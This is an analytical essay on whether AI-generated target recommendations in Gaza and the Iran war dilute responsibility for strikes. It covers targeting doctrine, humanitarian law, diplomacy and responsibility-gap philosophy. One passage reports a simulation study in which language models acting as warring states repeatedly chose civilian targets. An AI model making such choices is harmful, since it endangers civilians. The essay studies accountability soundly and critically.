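# Do machine target recommendations weaken responsibility for attacks?

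## How an attack is decided and where machine recommendations enter

Armed forces now use decision support systems, which analyse data such as drone video, intercepted calls and phone locations, and recommend a target or an action to a human, who decides. A machine recommendation is an output that proposes a person or an object for attack. Israel has used such systems in Gaza since October 2023, and the United States used one in its war with Iran in 2026. Sometimes a human approves a wrong recommendation and civilians die. Commanders, lawyers and philosophers disagree about who is then responsible. Some hold that whoever approved the strike is just as responsible as they would be without a machine recommendation. Others argue that there may be no one who deserves the blame, or that the blame spreads over so many people that none of them is really held accountable.

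Much of this disagreement depends on where the software enters the process that leads to a strike. Suppose an American analyst studying satellite images suspects that a warehouse holds rockets. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a targeting manual for the US armed forces, she nominates the warehouse for development and opens an electronic folder on it. The staff records in the folder what the building does, which parts of it matter, and where a bomb would have to land. When the folder meets the command's standards, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets. If the commander sees a high risk of mistaken identity, he can choose to ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, but their answers do not bind him. Their job is to clarify the uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

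A validation board then checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when it may use its weapons. If the warehouse passes, it joins the joint target list. One component of the force, such as the air component, nominates it for the coming period. Planners rank it against other nominations, identify a suitable weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Military lawyers advise throughout. The joint force commander approves, changes or rejects the ranked list before any order reaches a squadron. He normally bases this decision on a summary. Even before artificial intelligence was introduced, commanders already relied on the work of people they might never have met.

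### Six phases and the places for software

The manual divides this work into six phases, which staffs often run in parallel and repeat as the war changes. In the first, the commander sets objectives, priorities and the criteria for identifying targets. Software is little used in this phase, but a choice that looks technical can still belong to it. For example, whoever sets the score above which a system marks a person as a target is in effect writing targeting guidance.

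Machine recommendations matter most in target development, the second phase. Staff find, classify, check and rank possible targets, and software can make the first pass at each task. Image recognition picks out vehicles or disturbed ground. A classifier scores how closely a person resembles known fighters. An error made here carries over into the next phase, because the planners there work out how to hit a target such as a warehouse and rely on the target folder for what is inside it.

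In the third phase, planners match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, including civilian harm. The US services already had mathematical models of what a given bomb does to a given structure when the Joint Chiefs issued the manual. It forbids anyone to rely solely on "a mechanistic or numeric process" when authorising a strike that could kill civilians. A Washington Post investigation of December 2024, which drew on more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's systems, described a cruder method. A soldier said that his unit had to estimate how many people remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software counted the phones that connected to a nearby cell tower and divided the result by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If occupancy was 25 per cent or less, the software marked the building green, which was enough to send it to a commander for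 a decision. The formula did not account for phones without power or children without phones.

The fourth phase is the commander's decision and the assignment of forces. Here software can propose who should strike and how. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American staffs used their system during the war to find the unit best placed to hit a target and to generate courses of action, with attack routes and munitions.

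The unit that will strike does its own planning in the fifth phase. It must confirm that the target is what the folder describes and is still worth attacking. For unexpected targets, the staff compresses most of the earlier work into a quick sequence that American officers call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same general standard of diligence applies to these targets, but the staff may have less detail on file. Because time is shortest here, the staff is probably most tempted to accept an answer already on the screen. In the sixth phase the staff assesses the result. Software can help compare images from before and after the strike, but a force will learn that a recommendation was wrong only if someone checks who died.

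Lawyers advise throughout the process, so legal review is not a separate phase. A language model could plausibly draft the legal paragraph of a target folder, and a tired lawyer could sign it. It is unclear whether any force does this. The published description of the main American system covers language tools that answer questions about documents, propose courses of action and help staff apply the rules on sharing secrets with allies, but none that write the legal case for a strike.

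An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, whereas with a decision support system a human decides whether to act on the recommendation. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the two kinds of system by their functions, their effect on the decision to use force and the share of the targeting cycle they cover. In practice, a single human approval can be the only difference between them. The software company Palantir told the defence publisher Janes (2026) that a human operator can approve a target and leave the software to connect sensor to weapon; in trials, a soldier gave the approval by phone or tablet. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object more broadly to treating decision support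 as a harmless aid. They argue that once software identifies, selects and nominates targets, it can constrain the legally important choices even though a human gives the final approval.

### Maven, the Gospel and Lavender

The main American system, Maven Smart System, came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the lead contractor. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven puts data from many sources on a single map; the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone video. The user selects a box, compares the available aircraft or launchers by time, distance and fuel, orders the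 strike and watches its effect, all in one program. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels.

Maven clearly speeds up targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS analysts judge that it can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but their evidence concerns speed and staff numbers. They give no rate of false positives, the civilians or civilian objects that a system wrongly marks as lawful targets. That omission has mattered more since the American bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 157 people according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock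 and Dorsey, 2026).

Israel's Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites. According to The Washington Post, the software runs hundreds of predictive algorithms over intercepted messages, satellite images and social media, and produces the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Before the military automated this work, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day. The military announced in November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it to bomb 12,000 targets. It says such tools have made its strikes more accurate and reduced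 harm to civilians.

Former senior military officials complained to the newspaper that reports to top commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," one said. This affects responsibility because a commander who does not know that he is relying on a machine cannot allow for the mistakes it tends to make.

The dispute over Lavender, which marks people, is much sharper. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) made the system public. For this investigation, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. By their account, engineers trained the system on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they were a militant. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample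 of several hundred people the system had marked and found it right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers act on the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak the system marked some 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. He then had permission to bomb, subject to an assessment of the expected harm to others.

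The Israeli military denied nearly all of these claims. In its reply, which The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that being listed in it did not make anyone eligible for attack. It also said that its directives required analysts to verify independently that each target met the legal definition. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* offers a related defence, that the army uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, after which people corroborate the finding and lawyers review it.

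The Washington Post's account, published eight months later, falls between the two on some points and supports the officers on others. Three people familiar with the systems confirmed that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, soldiers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction, but the army cut this to one when the war began. One source said they sometimes had only to confirm that the target was male, and a soldier reported that some poorly trained troops attacked without any corroboration.

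The evidence weighs against the army's denial that Lavender predicts who is a militant. Besides the anonymous sources' accounts, +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that rated people by how closely they resembled known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He did not use the name Lavender, but his description is hard to reconcile with the army's claim that it had no such system.

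It is less certain how thoroughly people checked the recommendations. Both accounts could be accurate, because the military describes its directives and the officers describe what they did. Nobody outside the army knows how many strikes followed a 20-second look and how many followed five hours of work. Fortune (2024) could not verify the claims of +972's sources, none of whom were named. The Post's sources are also mostly anonymous and may include some of the same people. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute, states that outsiders cannot settle what is true without full access to the systems.

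The reported figures of 37,000 people marked and 90 per cent accuracy do not show that Lavender marked 3,700 people by mistake. The 37,000 was a peak, and the number changed with the threshold for marking someone. Officers told +972 that they lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. Mistakes would normally be more common at a lower threshold, so the error rate in a sample drawn at one threshold cannot be applied to a lower one. Not everyone on the list died in a strike. The 90 per cent also measured affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, and one source said that the training data had included civil defence workers. The share of people on the list whom the army could lawfully attack may therefore have been below 90 per cent.

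### The rules, and who answers for breaking them

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought, determines who is a lawful target. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and customary law. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, codifies the rules on attacks. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined it, but both accept much of it as customary law.

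The rule of distinction limits attacks to fighters and military objectives. Civilians are immune from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to limit harm to civilians. One of the main disputes is how much verification a machine recommendation requires. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. Proportionality is judged by what the commander could foresee beforehand, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach.

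Breaking these rules can lead to three forms of legal responsibility. Individual criminal responsibility falls on a person who commits, orders or assists a war crime. It requires a mental element, meaning intent, knowledge or another state of mind specified in the crime's definition. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* accordingly reserves the term war crime for serious violations with criminal intent. An officer who kills a civilian through an honest and reasonable mistake commits no crime, and much of the argument about machine recommendations concerns officers who were careless but not malicious.

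Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, even if the superior did not order them. The superior must have had effective control over the subordinates and must have known, or at least had reason to know, of the crimes.

Under state responsibility, a state must answer for breaches by its armed forces and make reparation, even if no one is convicted or the soldier at fault is never identified. Israel or the United States could therefore owe compensation for a strike for which no court could punish an individual.

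Moral responsibility differs from legal responsibility. Philosophers usually ask how much control a person had over what happened, and whether the person knew, or ought to have known, what was at stake. Moral responsibility comes in degrees and does not require a court ruling. People who are not criminally liable can still bear it, such as an engineer who noticed that the training data mixed rescue workers with fighters and said nothing. A person can also bear less moral than legal responsibility, such as a frightened conscript who had ten seconds to choose.

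Critics of machine recommendations make several claims about responsibility that people often confuse. Suppose Lavender marks a man because he carries a phone that used to belong to a Hamas fighter, an error that the officers described to +972, and the air force kills him by bombing his home.

Someone who sees a responsibility gap here believes that the death was wrongful but that no one meets the conditions for blame or guilt. The analyst trusted a system that his superiors had approved, the superiors knew nothing about the man who was killed, and the engineers ordered no strike. A single person who meets the conditions would refute the claim.

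On the dilution view, several people are responsible for the man's death, but each bears or feels less responsibility because the work passed through many hands or because nobody gave it more than a few seconds' judgment. How responsible people feel can differ from how responsible they are. An officer told +972 Magazine, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." His remark is evidence of how he felt, but it doesn't show whether he was any less to blame.

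Misplacement means blaming the wrong party. The analyst with his 20 seconds might face discipline while the officer who dropped the requirement for a second source does not. Misplacement can also occur alongside a gap, if an institution wants someone to punish and nobody deserves it. The wrong party may also be the software. In the weeks after the Lavender report, commentators imagined machines killing at whim. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, replied in +972 Magazine that people decide how an army uses such systems.

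## The view that responsibility stays with the commander

Defenders of the existing rules also start from Zach Campbell's point that people decide how an army uses its software. They include Pentagon lawyers, several academic specialists in the law of war and, partly for reasons of their own, governments that want no new treaty. In the case of the man with the second-hand phone, they would say that the recommendation gave an officer a false belief and the officer then chose to bomb. They would hold him to the same duty to take care before the strike, and to answer for it afterwards, as if an informant had given him the name.

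### Why the duties cannot pass to software

The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* gives the plainest official version of this view. The manual provides authoritative legal guidance for the department's personnel, according to *2023 Law of War Manual Revision* (2023), a notice on the West Point law blog Articles of War. The manual's passage on autonomous weapons places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons. Its drafters reason that an inanimate object cannot hold an obligation, so the law does not require a weapon to work out whether its target is lawful, but the people who use it must comply with these duties.

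Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, defends a similar reading against critics who say that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians. He replies that distinction is a rule about how combatants act: they must not make civilians the object of attack or attack indiscriminately. If he is right, an officer who acts on a list like Lavender's obeys or breaks the rule depending on what he knew and checked. The list itself does neither, whatever its error rate. *Autonomous Weapons*, an article on how existing law can regulate future weapons, states that IHL places its obligations on humans and that "these obligations cannot be delegated to machines".

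These writers had autonomous weapons in mind, but their case is easier to make for decision support, where a person approves each strike. Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013) argues that even when no human controls a particular engagement, a human decided how to program the weapon and is responsible for programming it to commit war crimes. A commander who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing is also responsible. Schmitt also cites the jurist Yoram Dinstein, who argued that indiscriminate use of a weapon in one battle does not make the weapon itself unlawful. Schmitt later examined Israel's systems under the same body of law in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024).

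His examples from 2013 are easy cases because somebody in them meant harm or should have known of it. Critics worry about cases in which everybody meant well but somebody was careless. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, answered the critics in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), arguing that existing law can hold people to account for what such weapons do. American military law partly supports him on carelessness. A court martial can convict a service member of dereliction of duty for neglect alone, so the prosecution need not prove a war crime to punish an officer who approved a strike without looking. Prosecutors may not bring such cases, however. Ford (2017) concedes that autonomy may make the law uncertain or difficult to apply, but still judges the present framework sufficient.

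Some strong critics of current practice accept that legal responsibility stays with the commander. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that decision support systems contributed to unlawful harm in Gaza, but that command responsibility persists whatever technology a force employs. They use the term loosely, to mean a commander's own duty to verify targets and weigh civilian harm rather than the doctrine on subordinates' crimes. In their view, the Gospel and Lavender systems could in principle have passed a formal legal review of new weapons, because the trouble lay mostly in how the army used them. The two camps therefore agree on much of the law but dispute whether armies behave as it assumes.

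### Software as one more fallible adviser

Commanders acted on bad information long before machines recommended targets. Informants lie or settle scores, allies pass on a name and withhold the source, and tired analysts misread photographs. Under the Pentagon's targeting manual, the commander still bears all the risk after intelligence agencies vet a target. Their vetting is the most respected advice of this kind, so it would be odd if a computer's recommendation took any risk off the commander.

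Machine advice is not new either. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes SAGE, the American air defence network of the late 1950s. SAGE combined reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States, automatically generated tracks of reported targets, and showed operators which defences were in range. The operators then ordered the engagement. Maven has a similar structure, but with vehicles and buildings as targets instead of aircraft. The Israeli military relied on the same idea in its 2024 reply to The Guardian, describing its information systems as tools for the analysts who identify targets.

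A defender can go further and argue that software is in one respect a better source of advice than a person, because testers can measure how often it is wrong, while few informants have a known error rate. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, the army knew that the system had been wrong about roughly one person in ten in its sample. An officer who acts on a recommendation knowing that figure has more to explain than one who trusted a neighbour's word.

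The comparison with human sources has weak points. An officer can ask an informant how he knows, and an honest analyst can admit that she is guessing. A score of 83 out of 100 comes with no reasons unless the designers built in a way to show them. Assaad and Dorsey consider models that nobody can question in this way ill suited to military decisions. A defender can fairly reply that if an officer cannot find out why a system marked someone, and has nothing else to go on, relying on it is unreasonable and the fault is his. Nobody can punish software as they could punish a lying informant, but this does not matter much. Armies have relied on radar and maps, which nobody can punish either, without anyone concluding that responsibility had vanished.

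The analogy between a targeting system and an informant is harder to defend when errors occur at scale. An informant with a grudge produces one false name, or a few. If engineers label rescue workers as fighters in the training data, the system may mark rescue workers all over the territory, and each approving officer sees only his own case, which looks ordinary. Even the most careful review of a single strike would not reveal the pattern. The people best placed to catch it are those who chose the data, accepted the test results and set the threshold. Defenders can correctly reply that these are people too and that the law reaches some of them. But that moves responsibility from the commander who approves strikes to officials and engineers who may never see one. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that responsibility stays with the commander than against the broader claim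 that it stays with humans.

### Whether logs make people easier to hold to account

Spoken advice leaves little trace, but Maven's users already handle a strike from start to finish in one program, which could record who took each step and when. With a complete record for the man with the phone, investigators could see his score, the threshold on that day and who had lowered it, which files the approving officer opened and how long he looked at them. Timestamps would also settle much of the dispute over how long Israeli officers spent on Lavender's recommendations.

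This is the most original part of the view, and it may well be right about what software could do, but it depends on somebody wanting the record. Assaad and Dorsey argue that designers must build in auditability from the start, and they report that developers have often sidelined or cut short the usual testing and verification for the sake of speed. They also note that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators later turned it to targeting. A legal review of the original tool would not have covered the new use, and early decisions about what to log could easily have missed it too. The Israeli reports to commanders are a warning, because staff left out whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, which the software could presumably have recorded.

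Even a good log records less than a court needs to know. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) examines the technical protocols that identify and authorise AI agents, meaning systems that act without a human approving each step. Those protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. Decision support is a simpler case because a named person gives the approval. But a log entry with his name and the time shows only that he approved, not whether he weighed anything before doing so. The entry also makes him the easiest person to find, though he may not be the person most at fault.

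The army that carried out the strike owns the log and will usually classify it, and no general rule of IHL obliges the army to publish targeting records. Logs therefore help most where an army already investigates itself seriously.

### What states have agreed

The binding law is international humanitarian law (IHL), both treaty and custom. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) describes it as technology neutral. IHL covers an attack that began with a machine recommendation just as it covers any other. Most of what states have added concerns autonomous weapons, and none of the additions below is a treaty.

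Much of the added material comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms and now has 128 parties. In 2019 the parties reaffirmed that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another is that forces must operate such systems within a responsible chain of human command. This wording strongly supports the view that responsibility stays with the commander, but the principles are not binding, and the parties wrote them for autonomous weapons, not for machine target recommendations.

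An expert group has since tried to make the principles firmer. Its draft still included the sentence on accountability in March 2026, when the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed it in *Box V* (2026). On 4 September the group adopted a report by consensus. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the agreed elements require human judgment and control and include measures on responsibility, according to an unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced out important paragraphs at the last minute. None of this work directly covers decision support. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier version of the group's draft, characterises an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without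 intervention, which excludes a system that proposes a target to an officer.

The Convention's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts are to draw up an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the last night of drafting. At about two in the morning, the draft included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been deleted.

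Russia's stated reason is a diplomatic version of this view. Its delegate had said in September that existing IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI, that human control matters, and that each state should choose the methods of control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Because this position suits governments that want few restrictions, their endorsement is weak evidence for it, though that does not make it wrong. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

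The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers military AI in general, including decision support. The endorsing states accept that they should use AI within a responsible human chain of command, that defence personnel should be able to audit the systems, and that users need training to reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow machine advice when it is wrong. The declaration is not binding. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, also from 2023, binds the department's staff and requires those who authorise, direct or operate weapons to use appropriate care, but it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems rather than software that only advises.

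The newest item is also the least detailed. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first covers much more, since bombing one man's home is a military decision but hardly a major operation. Either version would be satisfied by an officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds and approves the strike. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding will work. Voice of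 America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks.

### What the view has to show

Few dispute that the duties fall on people, but that alone does not keep responsibility with the commander in any sense that matters to the victims.

For responsibility to stay with the commander, existing standards must be able to separate reasonable reliance on a recommendation from careless reliance. Military lawyers have long experience judging whether a second human source was necessary, but much less judging a score whose reliability changes when someone lowers a threshold. If nobody can say what a reasonable officer would do with a score of 83, the commander has a duty that courts cannot apply.

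The human must also actually decide. Hollis (2016) asked how to understand legal reasoning that happens with little or no human interaction. He was writing about autonomous systems, but a decision support system can create much the same situation if the approving officer has neither the time nor the information to find a reason to refuse. On paper, the Israeli directives would meet the requirement for a human decision, but the officers who spoke to +972 deny that it was met in practice. Experiments on how people handle machine advice are relevant to which outcome is more likely under pressure.

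When a strike goes wrong, someone has to answer for it. State compensation would help the victims' families, but it would not show that responsibility stays with the commander. Defenders of that view need cases in which an inquiry traced responsibility past the analyst who approved the target to the officer who dropped the requirement for a second source or lowered the threshold for targeting.

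## The view that no one may be to blame

An inquiry could trace every decision behind a mistaken strike and still find that nobody did anything wrong. Some philosophers think that machines that learn will make this happen regularly. Their argument is about moral blame, because criminal guilt has its own rules about the accused's state of mind. The best-known versions of the argument are older than any of the systems used in Gaza or Iran.

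### Control, knowledge and machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary idea that it is fair to hold a person responsible for an act only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. Philosophers call these the knowledge condition and the control condition.

He argues that the operating manual for an ordinary machine determines who had control. It describes how the device will behave, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault because nobody expects a candle to explode.

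Machines that learn disrupt this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to steer. It falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover acted on data it gathered on Mars. Matthias also describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The designers of a neural network cannot directly inspect what it has learned, so they can only run test cases and check the output. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them.

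In a footnote, he also argues that statistics do not help to decide who is responsible, since knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error. Of his claims, this one matters most for targeting, where an error rate may be the main thing an army knows about its software.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) extended the argument to war and added the moral premise that a side fights justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. Soldiers owe this even to their enemies, he argues, and a dead man's relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft is working properly and bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow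 asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

The programmer is to blame if she was negligent. But if the makers warned that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. And a machine that learns from its surroundings will act in ways its makers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the makers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

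Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery, where whoever orders the barrage accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair for weapons that are merely unreliable. But an autonomous weapon is supposed to choose its own targets, and the commander's orders influence that choice without determining it. In his view, punishing the commander becomes less fair as the choice becomes more fully the weapon's own.

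The remaining candidate is the machine itself, which could be responsible only if it could appropriately be punished. Sparrow thinks punishment requires something that can suffer in a way other people would take seriously. A penalty without such suffering would not satisfy a victim's relatives. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a person at risk.

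Sparrow likens such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. He concludes that deploying the weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that nobody is responsible for some deaths, but he objects to a means of fighting that typically leaves nobody responsible.

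### From weapons to advice

In the same paper, Sparrow considers requiring a human to approve every attack. He expects this to avoid the problem for a while, until battle moves too fast to keep a human involved. He then raises a harder case, in which a fighter pilot relies on a display that is effectively a decision support system. Its software turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and the pilot fires because an icon wrongly marks a target as a foe. Sparrow asks whether anyone can still hold the pilot responsible, and leaves the question open.

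Much of Sparrow's reasoning about weapons does not apply to the pilot. A recommendation kills nobody until a person acts on it, and that person can refuse. After she gives the order, no machine makes a further choice. Sparrow argues that when makers warn users about errors, responsibility passes from the programmer to the user. Here, the user is someone who picks the individual target.

The knowledge condition is harder to meet. Suppose an officer sees a name, a score of 83 and nothing else that she can interpret. She controls the strike, but she does not know that the man is a civilian with a second-hand phone, and she cannot learn this from the score. The engineers did not know either, because nobody can list everything a network has learned. If blame requires knowledge, it seems that nobody is to blame.

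Matthias's argument supports this version. He holds that people cannot supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over them. He also rejects the idea that a human expert could verify each output, because nobody would need the machine if experts were available for every case. Targeting seems to fit this argument, since the Gospel produced targets far faster than analysts could without it.

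Checking a lead is usually much easier than finding it. Software may be needed to pick one name out of a whole population, but two analysts could find out in an afternoon that the man drives an ambulance. If an army cannot check names as fast as its software proposes them, it can choose to approve fewer strikes.

A more basic problem with the argument from ignorance is that ignorance excuses people only when they are not to blame for it. The officer with the bare score knows that she does not know why the system marked the man. If the evidence in front of her is not good enough to kill on, given how often the system errs, she is to blame for acting on it. If it is good enough, she acted reasonably and the death is an accident. Opacity by itself does not create a third possibility. It can shift the blame to someone else, such as a superior who assured her that the tests had gone well when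 they had not. People may then blame the wrong person, but someone is still to blame.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, sees the main ethical danger as commanders using machines as a pretext for giving up their own judgment. He is less worried that machines will acquire moral standing.

Machine behaviour is also more predictable than Matthias suggests. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which three general-purpose language models played the warring states and chose their actions. All three chose civilian targets, Llama 3.1 an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 2.5 an average of 0.90 times. These models are now old, and they were acting as agents rather than advising a human. Still, although nobody could have foreseen a particular bad choice, anyone choosing between these two models could have known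 which made more of them.

### Which step each reply rejects

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who worry about them. It is more useful here to sort them by which step of the argument they reject.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the step about control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order of his would reliably bring it about and it would not occur without that order. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another one or nothing. But he does control whether the drone is there and might bomb somebody, and Himmelreich thinks he can be responsible for taking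 that risk. Himmelreich compares him to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer's inability to control which captive dies does not excuse him.

The outcome the commander controls is little more than the deployment itself, so the reply depends on treating deployment as a gamble with people's lives. That seems right, and it answers Sparrow's objection about control. The reply is hardly needed for machine recommendations, because the officer controls the particular strike as well as the risk.

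Himmelreich says much less about knowledge. He argues that anyone can foresee some mistakes, that armies test systems before using them, and that people should have to know more when the stakes are higher. He admits that this is not conclusive, but it is enough to show what is wrong with Matthias's footnote about lifts. An officer who knows a system's error rate knows how large a risk she is taking, even if she can't tell from it whether a particular man is a civilian. People can be to blame for taking a reckless risk without knowing whom it will harm. An officer who knew the result of the army's own check on Lavender could hardly claim that she was unaware of the risk.

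Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that some deaths will be nobody's fault but reject Sparrow's moral premise that this rules a weapon out. They illustrate this with a bridge. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because a driver took a seven-ton truck across when the limit was five, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make every bridge withstand such floods could do more good elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. For military robots, public authorities would set this level, engineers would build to it and commanders would stay within the conditions it assumes. Each would be to blame for deaths caused by failing to do so, but no one would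 be to blame for the remaining deaths.

They attach two conditions. Civilians on the other side must face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. Villagers below a new dam similarly face a new danger, that it will burst, but are better off if floods would otherwise have drowned more of them.

This argument also applies well to decision support, provided that systems are judged by the total risk to civilians and not only by accuracy, which armies like to talk about. Suppose that analysts working alone would propose 1,000 targets and get 10 per cent wrong, and that with software they would propose 5,000 and get 5 per cent wrong. The error rate would halve, but the number of wrong targets would rise from 100 to 250. A faster campaign might save lives by ending the war sooner, but somebody would have to show that. Simpson and Müller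 therefore succeed in rebutting the claim that a death for which no one is to blame is enough to condemn a weapon. But their argument does not justify any particular system until someone has compared the total risk to civilians with and without it, and the published figures on Maven, the Gospel and Lavender do not allow that comparison.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people can be responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents, who are entitled to ask him what happened. Kiener concludes that a person who did everything right is still answerable for a harm if he caused it, even in small part, and had a duty to guard against it. Engineers, testers,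 regulators and users can all be answerable for the same death, so Kiener describes an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He concedes that most philosophers do not recognise this as genuine responsibility.

An officer who approves a mistaken strike fits his conditions exactly, and his view partly meets Sparrow's demand that relatives get an answer. But it gives them no one to blame, and it assumes they can ask someone for that answer, which is a large assumption when the army that bombed the house keeps its file on the strike secret.

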